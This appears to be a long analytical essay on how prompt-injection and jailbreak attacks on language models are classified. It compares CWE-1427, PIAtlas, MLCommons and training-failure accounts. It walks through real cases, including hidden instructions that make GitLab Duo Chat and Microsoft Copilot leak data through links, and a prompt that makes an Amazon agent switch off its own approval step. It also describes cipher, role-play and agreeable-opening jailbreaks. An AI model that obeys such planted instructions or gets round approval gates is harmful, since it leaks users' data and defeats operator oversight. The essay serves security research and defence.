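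In the other example, a joke-telling agent has a secret in its developer's instructions, and a user gets it to reveal the secret. MITRE first suggests telling the model to refuse such requests. It claims this greatly reduces the risk, but warns that only thorough testing and monitoring could confirm that. It then offers a better repair, leaving the secret out of the instructions, which makes the attack pointless without neutralizing anything.

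In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which argues against treating prompt injection like older kinds of injection. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, so developers can send the user's text separately from the command, in a parameterised query, and the engine will never run that text as an instruction. Websites that do this have removed the SQL injection flaw, not just made it harder to exploit.

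A language model has no corresponding distinction between data and instructions. It receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction. Nothing in the model's design marks that text as data only. Developers can train the model to give priority to their own instructions, highlight which text is data, or try to detect attacks. David C describes all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and that it would be better to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

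A confused deputy is a trusted program that an attacker tricks into using its powers on the attacker's behalf. CWE already lists this flaw as CWE-441, and David C links to that entry. His argument is therefore compatible with listing weaknesses. He disputes where prompt injection belongs in the list, which affects how developers should address it. They should clean the input if it is a kind of command injection, but if it is a kind of confused deputy, they should assume that the model will sometimes follow the attacker's instructions and limit what it can then do.

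One argument for MITRE's choice is that neutralization is a matter of degree. Few defences are perfect, but clearly marking untrusted text makes a product safer. MITRE also thinks the distinction between control and data is less fundamental to CWE than many AI researchers believe, because CWE is about behaviour. But a useful weakness entry should separate products that have the flaw from products that do not. If David C is right, every product that gives untrusted text to a language model has this flaw permanently. A developer would then learn little from the label beyond the fact that the product uses a language model.

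### Two vulnerabilities under one label

Two vulnerabilities, one at GitLab and one at Amazon, show how the label works in practice. GitLab hosts software projects, and its assistant, Duo Chat, answers questions about them. In March 2024 a researcher found that an attacker could hide instructions in a public comment. If another user asked Duo Chat about the discussion, it could collect private information and put it in a harmless-looking link, which sent the information to the attacker when clicked. *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat* (joaxcar, 2024) reports that the attack worked about one time in three.

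joaxcar separated two faults. The assistant treated other people's comments as part of its instructions, which would probably be hard to fix. It could also create links to any outside site, which would be easy to fix by not displaying links, allowing only approved sites or warning users before they left GitLab. GitLab (2025) issued a patch the following February for what became CVE-2024-3303, and did not describe the change in its notice. For a later flaw in the same assistant, the programmer Simon Willison reports that GitLab restricted links and images to trusted sites.

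The vulnerability at Amazon, CVE-2026-78379, was in a package of tools for building agents. One tool ran Python code on the agent's computer, but first asked a human operator for approval. Another let the agent call several tools at once. AWS's *Consent bypass in Strands Agents Tools python_repl tool* (2026) explains that a crafted prompt could make the agent use the second tool to switch off the approval step in the first. Amazon fixed this by reading the approval setting only from the computer's own configuration, which the operator controls. The same prompt can still manipulate a model, but the model can no longer skip approval this way.

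AWS also noted that the bypass worked only if the same agent had both tools, so operators who could not upgrade could block it by removing either one. These requirements are close to what Bishop called primitive conditions, and AWS could state them without knowing why the model obeys the attacker.

GitLab used the name of CWE-1427 as the title of its CVE record, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025). Amazon opened its description with almost the same words, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-78379 Detail* (2026). In both products, an attacker's text misled a model. Both repairs were outside the prompt, but they had little else in common. A developer at Amazon who read about GitLab's links would not have learned to look for an approval setting.

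Three other Amazon bulletins from the same summer, all about the Strands Agents Tools package, would have been more useful to that developer: AWS's *Prompt injection bypasses shell tool consent gate in Strands Agents Tools* (2026), *Incorrect authorization in Strands Agents Tools http_request tool* (2026) and *Insecure direct object reference in Strands Agents Tools memory tools* (2026).

| Published in 2026 | What the model could wrongly control | What an attacker could do | How Amazon described the flaw |
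|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | The server that web requests pass through | Steal the operator's credentials | Incorrect authorization |
| 3 August | Whether system commands need approval | Run commands on the agent's computer | Prompt injection |
| 6 August | Whose stored memories a tool opens | Read or change another customer's memories | Insecure direct object reference |
| 25 August | Whether Python code needs approval | Run Python code on the agent's computer | Improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting |

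In each case, Amazon had let the model control something that only the operator or the surrounding system should have set. A label for that mistake would have grouped all four and pointed to one repair, taking the setting out of the model's control. Instead, two share a label with GitLab's flaw, and the other two have different labels. The shared label helps someone find cases in which injected text caused harm, but that is a way of grouping attacks, and CWE is supposed to group flaws.

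Labellers also apply CWE-1427 inconsistently. MITRE advises them that jailbreaks, and prompts built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, may need a different entry. The GitLab attack arrived in a third party's comment, so its label is doubtful under MITRE's guidance. NVD did not adopt the label. It recorded in August 2025 that it had too little information to choose a weakness, according to yack.one's *CVE-2024-3303*, a copy of the NVD page. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a public list of records with this label, includes a jailbreak in which a user could talk a chatbot called Millie into giving prohibited answers.

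In early December 2026, CIRCL listed 32 records under CWE-1427. One describes an IBM operating system that could load the wrong program library, and it doesn't mention a language model. Whoever filed it may have meant CWE-427, the entry for unsafe search paths. With so few records, one such error makes up 3 per cent of the total.

Another of the 32 concerns Kiro Web, an Amazon coding product that failed to sanitize content properly. CIRCL's copy has two labels, CWE-1427 and operating-system command injection. Attackers could exploit the flaw only when the agent ran certain models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 or GLM-5. The cause was therefore partly the product's code and partly how those models repeated what they read.

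### The same complaints about ordinary software

Some of this trouble predates AI. People who label conventional vulnerabilities often choose entries that are too broad. MITRE says its project leaders discussed this problem in a May 2026 podcast. Entries also overlap, and some describe flaws in much finer detail than others.

Li and colleagues met all of these problems when they tried to sort their 1,359 vulnerabilities. They had identified 135 CWE entries that they could have used as classes, but the entry for incorrect authorization covered two quite different mistakes. In one, an overly broad list of approved items let requests skip a check by the model. In the other, the application accepted the model's decision where it should have required a human's approval, which narrowing the list would not fix.

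CWE also has separate entries for mistakes that belong together. One entry is for applications that fail to check whether a model's answer is of the right type, and another is for those that fail to check whether the model's probabilities add up to one. Li and colleagues considered both to be inadequate checking of the model's response. They also objected that some entries are special cases of others, as storing secrets unencrypted in a file is a special case of storing them unencrypted anywhere. This objection is weaker, since a hierarchy is supposed to contain special cases, and it matters mainly to people who want to count each vulnerability once.

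They therefore sorted the vulnerabilities into 17 types by how each failure happened and which security function it affected, and kept the CWE entries as supplementary notes. The types suit the applications they studied, and some, such as letting an action proceed when the model's check fails, could also apply to agents. But sorting this way also meant choosing one principal defect for each vulnerability, and other analysts might choose differently. We won't know whether the 17 types are more reliable than CWE until two teams independently sort the same reports.

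A team led by Irena Bojanova at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has developed a more radical alternative, the Bugs Framework. The team describes each weakness as a cause, an operation that goes wrong and a consequence, and a vulnerability as a chain in which the consequence of one weakness becomes the cause of the next. Analysts then do not need to find a single entry that fits the whole vulnerability, and they can see several places to break the chain.

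In this style, an analyst could say roughly that the developers of the Amazon tool let callers supply the approval setting, the tool accepted the value the model passed on, and the code ran without approval. Each step is specific enough to suggest a repair. But the chain has to start earlier, with the model reading an attacker's text and acting on it. For that step, an analyst can name the input and the result but not the operation inside the model that went wrong.

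## The case for sorting attacks by how their text is built

An analyst who cannot see what went wrong inside a model can still examine the text of the attack. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)⁵⁰, or 10²⁵⁰, possible texts of just 50 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, though, and attackers seem to rely on a few familiar moves, such as posing as someone with authority, disguising the request, or forbidding the model to refuse. If so, a list of the moves could stay short however many wordings attackers invent.

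*SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) develops this idea in the most detail, for prompt injection. It distinguishes an injected text's *request* (what the attacker wants done), *delivery* (how the text reaches the model) and *construction* (everything else about how the attacker wrote it). Its taxonomy, PIAtlas, sorts attacks by construction alone.

### Six decisions, six classes

Many catalogues start from a pile of examples. Damianakis and Psounis started by holding the attacker's request fixed and asking what else in the text the attacker could change to make the model comply. In their running example, the attacker wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. They describe the assistant's model as making six decisions:

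1. It reads the text.
2. It attributes the text to a source.
3. It recognises the text as an instruction and ranks it against the instructions it already has.
4. It weighs the reasons for complying.
5. It judges the request within a situation, such as a real task or a story.
6. It chooses the form of its response.

Each decision depends on a different part of the text. An attacker can change any of these parts while asking for the same thing, so each part gets its own class.

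| Class | What the attacker changes | Example | A defence aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | An order to disregard earlier instructions | Training the model to rank instructions by source |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | A counterfeit system message | Keeping instructions and data in separate, marked fields |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is to inspection | A cipher or a rare language | Decoding text before checking it |
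| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A false claim to be the user's boss | Verifying authority outside the prompt |
| Scenario framing | The situation | A role play | Training the model to behave the same way inside a fiction |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | A ban on refusing | Checking the model's answer |

The classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Structural spoofing, for example, is divided by which trusted element the text imitates, and social engineering by which principle of persuasion it uses.

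Under this scheme, the chatbot user who tried a role play, a cipher and a rare language used two kinds of construction, because the cipher and the rare language both count as obfuscation. Strictly, PIAtlas covers only attacks that override the instructions of an application or its user, so it excludes jailbreaks of a bare chatbot. But attackers use the same constructions in both kinds of attack.

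Labels apply to stretches of text, not to whole attacks, so an attack can carry several. Damianakis and Psounis compare this to chemistry, where each element has one place in the periodic table but a molecule can contain many elements. Bishop and Bailey's complaint about overlapping classes then applies only when people disagree about the same few words. A labeller settles such cases by asking which part of the text the words change. A claim of authority is social engineering in ordinary prose, but structural spoofing if the attacker makes it with a fake system tag. Arguing that the model should not refuse is social engineering, while forbidding it to refuse is output coercion.

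### When to add a class, and what to leave out

Damianakis and Psounis call the six classes a heuristic approximation and set four conditions for adding a seventh:

- It must work by changing something that no existing class covers.
- It must not be expressible as a technique of an existing class without changing how it works.
- It must recur in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
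- It must have its own kind of defence.

They would merge two classes if models turned out to make the two decisions as one, or if every technique in one class fitted into the other without changing how it works. The first condition is unusual for an attack taxonomy because it depends on facts about models, not only about texts.

Proponents of this approach have so far found a category for every attack they have considered. In one well-known attack, the user escalates gently over a long conversation. They label it turn by turn as social engineering, because it exploits earlier commitments. Another attack fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies, and they classify it as structural spoofing.

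PIAtlas's categories leave out how the attack was delivered, what the attacker wanted and how the attack was found. An instruction planted in an agent's memory therefore falls in the same category as the same instruction typed into a chat window, whether a person or an algorithm wrote it. This avoids the mixture of methods, outcomes and flaws in the OWASP lists, but it also means that a team using PIAtlas needs other schemes to record much of what happened in an incident.

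### What the labelled attacks contain

To compare the scheme with real attack texts, Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets and removed exact duplicates, which reduced 868,374 records to 444,498. They then had the language model Claude Opus 5.5 label 8,663 templates and quote the words that justified each label. The templates are mostly attack texts with the request replaced by a placeholder. Of the 8,663, 4,663 are "curated" templates from thirteen benchmarks. The other 4,000 are a random sample from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences.

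The median curated template has two classes and three techniques. About 77 per cent of curated templates have one or two classes, and none has more than five. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers choose from a small set of combinations. That describes the classes fairly well, but the templates contain 631 different combinations of classes and techniques, so a defender who has to deal with each technique separately faces a much larger set.

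Instruction manipulation appears in 99 per cent of the curated templates, almost by definition, since even a plain command counts. In practice, only the other five classes distinguish one template from another. Because the class is so broad, a complete defence against it would have to stop models from obeying commands in untrusted text, a problem that David C of the NCSC thinks may never be fully solved.

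The labels show what some popular benchmarks omit. Of four benchmarks that researchers commonly use to evaluate defences for agents, ASB and InjecAgent cover only two classes each, and AgentDojo and AgentDyn cover four. None of them includes a template with scenario framing, so a defence could get a perfect score on all four and still fail against a simple role play. Even the count of four is generous, because a class is counted if it appears in at least 5 per cent of a benchmark's templates, and AgentDyn has only eleven templates, so a single template is enough to meet that threshold.

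The competition entries look very different from the curated templates. ASB complicates the comparison because it supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 curated templates, all built from five wrappers and 400 tool names. The middle column below therefore excludes ASB, with figures calculated from the published counts.

| Class | All curated templates | Curated without ASB | LLMail-Inject sample |
|---|---|---|---|
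| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 32% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 9% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 52% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 24% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 15% | 12% |

Damianakis and Psounis infer that adaptive attackers favour classes that benchmarks under-sample. The difference is large for structural spoofing and obfuscation whether or not ASB is included, but excluding ASB removes more than half of the difference for social engineering.

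The figures also measure attempts rather than successes, and only about 1.4 per cent of the distinct LLMail-Inject submissions achieved their goal. The assistant's defences included classifiers that inspected incoming text, which gave attackers a good reason to disguise their attacks. People facing other defences might choose differently. The finding rests on one competition, as Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge, but it supports their advice that benchmarks should include attacks by people who can respond to a defence.

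They also checked whether six classes are enough by going through 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes, and found none that required a seventh. They matched 779 to at least one class and judged that the other 709 concerned something else, such as the attacker's goal.

This is weaker evidence than one might infer from the numbers. The same two people designed the classes and did the matching, and they had drawn on the published attacks when choosing the six parts. Any injection that fits nowhere else also counts as instruction manipulation, so the scheme can classify almost any injection. A stricter test would be to have people who did not design PIAtlas look for attacks that fit a class only in name.

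### EchoLeak in two schemes

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025, shows what we capture and what we miss when we describe an attack by how its text is built. An attacker could email an employee, and Copilot would later retrieve the email while answering an unrelated question. Copilot would then follow the email's instructions and leak confidential data, without the employee clicking on anything.

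Damianakis and Psounis find both instruction manipulation and social engineering in the email. The attacker manipulated the instructions by addressing them to the human recipient instead of the assistant and making them look like routine steps. This helped the email get past a classifier that looked for injections. The social engineering was a compliance pretext for not mentioning the email.

That description omits most of what made EchoLeak remarkable. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) reports that the attacker repeated the instructions under many topic headings so that Copilot would retrieve them for a wide range of questions. The data then left through an image link that used an approved Microsoft address. PIAtlas treats both techniques as delivery.

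McHugh, of the security company Preamble, proposes recording seven components of an attack instead, including how the text arrives, what it asks for and how the results get back to the attacker. In this scheme, EchoLeak is mainly a case of "capability abuse", in which an agent misuses access it already has. McHugh's record is more useful for stopping the leak, because blocking the outgoing link works however the email is worded. PIAtlas identifies the kind of instruction that the classifier missed, so it is more useful for improving the classifier.

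The two accounts also differ about the email itself. McHugh lists "structural separators" among its features, which sound like structural spoofing, but Damianakis and Psounis do not assign that class to EchoLeak. Both accounts cite Aim Labs' disclosure, so the difference is probably one of interpretation or labelling.

Damianakis and Psounis analysed thirteen disclosed incidents, including EchoLeak, and needed no more than three classes for any one of them. They concede that in many of the incidents "the operative trick is the delivery". Most involved agents or assistants that could fetch outside content or use tools. In such systems, the attacker's route through the system matters at least as much as the wording, as the case for technique catalogues would suggest.

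### One label or several

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, took the opposite approach to labels in February 2026. Its taxonomy covers jailbreaks that consist of a single message, and gives each prompt exactly one place. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, divide these prompts into four families:

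- *Perturbation*: the attacker changes the surface of the request, for example with misspellings or synonyms, and keeps its meaning.
- *Encoding abuse*: the attacker hides the request in a code or an unusual format.
- *Overt carriers*: the attacker openly tells the model to ignore its rules or adopt an unrestricted persona.
- *Composition and ordering*: the attacker arranges or splits up the parts of the prompt, for example by putting a harmful request after harmless context.

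If a prompt combines several methods, the labeller chooses the dominant one. Maple and colleagues leave prompts with no clearly dominant method for a later version.

Maple and colleagues give each attack only one label, with auditors in mind. MLCommons (2026) explains that organisations need to justify what a benchmark covers and to reproduce its results. Suppose a benchmark has 50 cipher attacks, 50 role plays and 20 attacks that combine the two. If an attack can have several labels, each class has 70 members, for a total of 140 from only 120 attacks. A success among the 20 raises the success rate of both classes without showing which method was responsible. With one label per attack, the totals add up, and an auditor who applies the same rules should get the same rates. Maple and colleagues also want to add new categories without moving old prompts, so that people can compare results from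 different years.

But a single label discards information that developers need. If an auditor labels a cipher inside a role play only as encoding abuse, a developer may fix the handling of ciphers and never learn that the role play would have worked without one. With both labels, the developer at least knows there are two things to test, and can try the cipher alone, the role play alone and then both together to find out which one matters.

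A benchmark that leaves out mixed prompts may also be least representative of the people who try hardest. In the labels from Damianakis and Psounis, about 77 per cent of the LLMail-Inject templates have three or more classes, compared with about 23 per cent of the curated ones. Those are prompt injections, so the proportions may differ for jailbreaks.

Using one label still requires judgment. Maple and colleagues want a prompt's category to depend only on what a labeller can observe in the prompt. Yet they divide perturbation into edits that an attacker made by hand for one prompt and edits developed for reuse, usually with automated tools. The same misspelling could be either. Damianakis and Psounis avoid this problem by ignoring how the attacker found the text.

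There is good reason for an auditor who publishes success rates to insist on one label per attack, and for an investigator or developer to want every label that applies. A benchmark could easily store a primary label for the totals and the full set for diagnosis.

### Whether labellers agree

Damianakis and Psounis report high agreement between human and model labels. Damianakis labelled 300 templates without seeing the language model's labels or the source of each template. The two sets of labels agreed on 97.7 per cent of decisions about whether a class was present, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.90 and 0.97 for every class. The model's labels were also consistent when it labelled the same 64 templates twice.

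However, Damianakis helped write the rules and was the only human labeller. The result shows that the rules are clear enough for a language model to apply them much as Damianakis does, but not that two security analysts at different companies would agree. Damianakis and Psounis accept that they have not measured agreement between people.

Damianakis and the model assigned exactly the same set of classes to 87 per cent of the templates, but exactly the same set of techniques to only 56 per cent. Most templates have several techniques, so many of these mismatches may be small. But developers would write tests or training examples for specific techniques, so errors at that level affect what they build.

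Taxonomists disagree about what labellers should look at. McHugh wants labels to follow the attacker's intent, because many wordings can lead an agent to the same action. Parker, Simpson and Lu (2025), in *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering*, keep intent separate because it is "rarely visible in prompts". Their taxonomy, from the security company HiddenLayer, allows techniques to overlap and lets analysts infer the objective later from context. Parker and colleagues have the better argument on agreement between labellers, because two people can point to the same fake tag more easily than they can establish what the attacker wanted. McHugh concedes that analysts will differ over where one objective ends and the next begins.

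People who study the same kind of text have not settled on the same classes either. *Guarding the Guardrails*, a 2026 paper by Giarrusso and colleagues, sorts jailbreaks into seven families: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. Iyer and colleagues have a taxonomy with 507 leaves. But role play and disguised text appear in PIAtlas, the MLCommons taxonomy and the seven families, which is modest evidence that these groups are not just one team's invention.

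Labels can be useful even without a consensus. McHugh reports that Giarrusso and colleagues raised GPT-5's jailbreak detection rate from 65.9 to 78.0 per cent by putting their taxonomy in its prompt. The gain is worthwhile, though a different list of attack types might have helped as much.

### Causes, or better-organised techniques?

Damianakis and Psounis say that each class works through its own "subversion mechanism". If these mechanisms cause the attacks to succeed, PIAtlas is a large improvement on a list of techniques, because attacks in the same class should succeed together and the same fix should work against all of them. But Damianakis and Psounis describe the six decisions as a simplified model of behaviour, not of architecture, and nobody measured them inside a language model. A language model might process a claim of authority and a fictional setting in a single step, or have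 no separate step for either.

The six decisions have some indirect support. Damianakis and Psounis point out that OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, gives guidance on five of them. For instance, it ranks instructions by the channel they arrive through and does not let role play override higher-ranking instructions. If OpenAI trains its models on these distinctions, the models may well learn to make them. But the distinctions a developer wants a model to make are only a rough guide to the ones it has learned.

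Obfuscation is the class most likely to contain several causes. It covers misspellings, ciphers, translations, requests in fragments and requests buried in padding. It also covers strings that look meaningless, which an algorithm finds by trial and error and attackers add to a request that may itself stay readable. Damianakis and Psounis write that one well-known algorithm searches for strings that force the model to begin its answer by agreeing. By their own account, that effect belongs to output coercion, but they usually classify the string as obfuscation because of how it looks.

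They also tested whether a computer could detect similarities between attacks with the same construction without using the labels. They used an encoder, a model that converts each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, and instructed it to represent each text's rhetorical strategy instead of its topic. An algorithm then sorted the 4,663 curated templates into 33 clusters. They scored how well the clusters matched the labels on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

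| Method of grouping | All curated templates | Without ASB |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder told to represent strategy | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Same encoder without that instruction | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Sorting by source benchmark | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The encoder therefore recovers some of the construction from the text. Once ASB is excluded, however, it does only slightly better than sorting by benchmark, and its clusters do not group the same techniques across benchmarks. In a simpler map with ten clusters, two templates from the same benchmark with the same techniques share a cluster 98 per cent of the time. When the two come from different benchmarks, the figure is 0.3 per cent, lower than the 1.3 per cent for templates from different benchmarks with different techniques.

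Damianakis and Psounis blame the encoder, which still responds to each benchmark's style of writing. They may be right, because people can see that two fake system messages are alike even when the wording differs. But the clusters still offer little independent support for classes that span benchmarks. The encoder is also a different model from the one under attack, so even perfect clusters would show only that the texts are similar, not that the attacks succeed for the same reason.

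*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that reproduces published jailbreaks and runs them under the same conditions, found that success against a single model could range from 0 to 94 per cent depending on the attack. A way of packaging a request that worked on one model could be nearly useless on another. Construction clearly matters, but predicting success also requires knowing the model. This is compatible with PIAtlas, whose classes could still predict well within each model.

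Researchers could check that by applying the tests of prediction and shared remedy to one model at a time. Damianakis and Psounis plan to retrain models on attacks from every class, then retest them on each class separately. In preliminary work, they used PIAtlas to guide automated attacks on recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, and succeeded at least once on a high share of tasks. They have not yet compared these results with those of the same search without the taxonomy, so the success may be due mostly to the attacking model.

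For now, PIAtlas is best seen as a well-organised list of techniques with a hypothesis about causes. It has explicit rules and separates how an attack is built from how it is delivered, which makes it more consistent than most earlier lists. But its classes describe what an attacker does to a text, whereas Wei and colleagues (2023) start from how safety training fails.

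## The case for sorting by what went wrong in training or system design

ChatGPT users were sharing jailbreaks on social media before anyone had a good explanation of why they worked. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) looked for an explanation in how developers train models. They proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Other researchers have since built on both ideas.

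### Two ways for safety training to fail

Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives usually fit together, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. For example, the attacker can make a harmful request and tell the model to begin its answer with a cheerful agreement. That instruction looks harmless, and developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model follows it. In ordinary text a refusal almost never follows a cheerful agreement, so the model's training in predicting text then favours answering the harmful request.

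Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to the score that developers try to raise during safety training. For InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 built on, the score was roughly

*preference − β × drift − γ × prediction error*

Here "preference" is how much people would like the answer, "drift" is how far the model has moved from its earlier version, and "prediction error" is how badly it predicts ordinary text. The developers choose β and γ, so they are trading safety against other goals even while they train the model to be safe. The same trade-off would apply to a larger model trained on the same score.

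Mismatched generalization arises because safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the first stage of training. A model may therefore learn to read Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, without being trained to refuse harmful requests written in it. When it receives such a request, the model understands and follows it.

The two causes lead to different predictions. If an attack works because objectives compete, it should fail when a neutral instruction replaces the one that conflicts with refusal. If it works because of mismatched generalization, it should succeed only on models capable enough to read the disguised request, so new weaknesses should appear as models improve.

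Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests, and labelled the answers by hand. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, however poor. On GPT-4, the agreeable opening worked for 22 per cent of requests, and a plain greeting in its place worked for 6 per cent. Rules banning common refusal phrases worked for 25 per cent, and the same rules reversed worked for none. Base64 worked for 34 per cent on GPT-4 and 38 per cent on Claude, but only 3 per cent on GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because that model could not read the encoding.

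All of these results go in the direction the two causes predict. The numbers are small, though, since 22 per cent of 32 requests is seven and 6 per cent is two. The firmest result is that an attack combining methods from both groups worked on GPT-4 for 94 per cent of the 32 requests, and for 93 per cent of another 317 that the researchers had not looked at while designing it.

### How the account has fared

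Developers replaced all three models long ago, so those success rates are not a reliable guide to current models. But *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), a study of which parts of a model take part in a jailbreak, still cites the two failure modes to explain why jailbreaks work.

Wei and colleagues could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, and they described their confirmation as indirect. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) adds some independent evidence. It compared individual attacks after fine-tuning models in ways that made them easier to jailbreak. Attacks based on competing objectives gave fairly uniform results. Many of those based on mismatched generalization got past the model's refusals but produced worse answers than attacks with similar refusal rates, probably because models write less well in ciphers and rare languages.

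This suggests that the members of each class share something besides the label. It also supports Wei and colleagues' warning about scale. They noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in a simple letter-substitution cipher, but that a later model might. If poor answers limit these attacks, the attacks will become more dangerous as models get better at unusual languages and codes, unless safety training keeps up.

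### More causes, and less agreement

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) redraws the two causes as regions on a map. The whole map is the text that a model learns from in its first stage of training. Two smaller regions, one of helpful answers and one of harmful ones, represent the later stage, when developers teach the model which answers people prefer. Objectives compete where these regions overlap, because an answer there is both helpful and harmful. Mismatched generalization occurs in the parts of the map that the later training never reached.

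They add a third cause, *lack of robustness*, for places inside the harmful region where developers supplied too few examples. A model may refuse a request there but comply after a small change, such as a paraphrase or a meaningless string added at the end. Attacks that exploit more than one cause go into a separate mixed class.

Sorting attacks by what went wrong in training makes it clearer which stage left a gap, but it is hard for an outsider to tell whether the safety data had no relevant examples or too few. Someone who has only the transcript of a successful attack in Swahili cannot tell whether to call it mismatched generalization (no examples) or lack of robustness (too few), because that depends on how many harmful requests in Swahili the safety data contained, which a developer can look up.

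Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* (2026), offer the most detailed recent scheme of this kind. They surveyed 43 jailbreak methods from 36 papers and sorted them into four types, each with its own kind of defence:

- *Out-of-distribution attacks* use languages or formats that are scarce in the training data. Developers can extend safety training to cover them.
- *Implicit pattern attacks* use habits that the model picked up from human writing, such as deferring to authority. Developers can train the model on examples of role play and false authority.
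- *Attention dilution* buries the harmful request in other material. Defenders can split the input and examine the pieces.
- *Prefix dependency* relies on the model's tendency to continue what it has begun to write. Defenders can check the answer during or after writing.

Zhou and colleagues trace out-of-distribution and implicit pattern attacks to training, and attention dilution and prefix dependency to the design of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. If they are right, better safety data alone cannot remove the last two.

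Zhou and colleagues also give a formula for each type. Dilution, for example, is the length of the disguised prompt divided by the length of the original request, multiplied by the model's attention to the distracting words divided by its attention to the harmful ones. If an attacker hides a request of 20 tokens in a prompt of 2,000, and the distracting words receive nine times as much attention, the dilution is 100 × 9, or 900. But the formula includes no threshold at which a model stops refusing. They concede that nobody can yet measure some of the other quantities, such as a model's ability to reconsider an answer partway through.

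The table compares how the three schemes explain the same attacks. The entries for Zhou and colleagues are their labels for one typical method of each kind.

| Attack | Wei and colleagues | Peláez-González and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | Mismatched generalization | Mismatched generalization | Out-of-distribution; attention dilution |
| Rare language | Mismatched generalization | Mismatched generalization | Out-of-distribution; implicit pattern |
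| Role play | Competing objectives | Competing objectives | Implicit pattern; attention dilution |
| Agreeable opening | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalization | Prefix dependency; implicit pattern |
| Meaningless string found by an algorithm | Not classified | Lack of robustness | Prefix dependency; implicit pattern |

The three schemes agree most closely on attacks that use ciphers and rare languages, which all three attribute at least partly to too little safety training. They disagree most about attacks that make a model start its answer by agreeing, which each scheme explains differently. Part of the reason is that Peláez-González and colleagues are thinking mainly of attackers who can write the beginning of the model's answer themselves, which a company can prevent by not offering that function to outsiders.

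### Can a cause this broad be wrong?

Critics can object that two or three causes are broad enough to fit almost any attack after the fact. The objection applies especially to mismatched generalization, because every successful jailbreak is an input to which safety training did not generalise. For instance, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, list educational pretexts under competing objectives, but they count the success of an attack built partly on an expert persona and an educational pretext as support for mismatched generalization.

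Many attacks also fit several causes. By a count of their published labels, Zhou and colleagues put 31 of the 43 methods in more than one type, and two in all four. They put 34 under implicit patterns, including meaningless strings found by an algorithm, which do not resemble any human habit. Because that class contains about four fifths of the methods, a developer learns little from knowing that an attack belongs to it.

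Zhou and colleagues tried their scheme on an attack published after they had finished collecting papers. The attack disguises harmful requests as calls to a tool and refines them over several turns. They assigned it to three of their four types and noted that it uses repeated attempts, as other attacks of one of those types tend to. The test is weak because almost any attack would fit a scheme that allows three labels out of four, and because that one type is defined as attacks found by searching, which usually takes repeated attempts.

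However, the overlap may come from the attacks themselves rather than from a fault in the schemes. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) concludes that jailbreaks interfere with several stages of a model's processing rather than using a single loophole. Even the Base64 attack seems to have two causes. On GPT-4, it worked for 34 per cent of requests when both the request and the answer were in Base64, but for 9 per cent when only the request was. Wei and colleagues infer that what the model has already written affects whether it refuses, which is also how the agreeable opening works. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) keeps the earlier rule of one label per attack, although a single attack can have two causes.

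Two causes need not be a problem. If an attack needs both, a developer can stop it by removing either one, as with Bishop's primitive conditions. What matters then is whether each cause points to a different repair, and proponents can fairly say that it does:

- For competing objectives, developers have to change what they reward. Wei and colleagues suggest teaching human values from the first stage of training instead of adding them at the end.
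- For mismatched generalization, developers have to extend safety training to everything the model can understand. Any separate filter must be about as capable as the model, because a filter that cannot read Base64 will let it through.
- For lack of robustness, developers have to train on many slightly altered versions of requests that the model already refuses.

This reply also makes the causes testable. If a developer adds many more languages and codes to safety training, disguised requests should start to fail while agreeable openings keep working. If both kinds of attack come to succeed equally rarely, the distinction was not much use. The developer can write down the prediction beforehand because it knows what the safety data contains.

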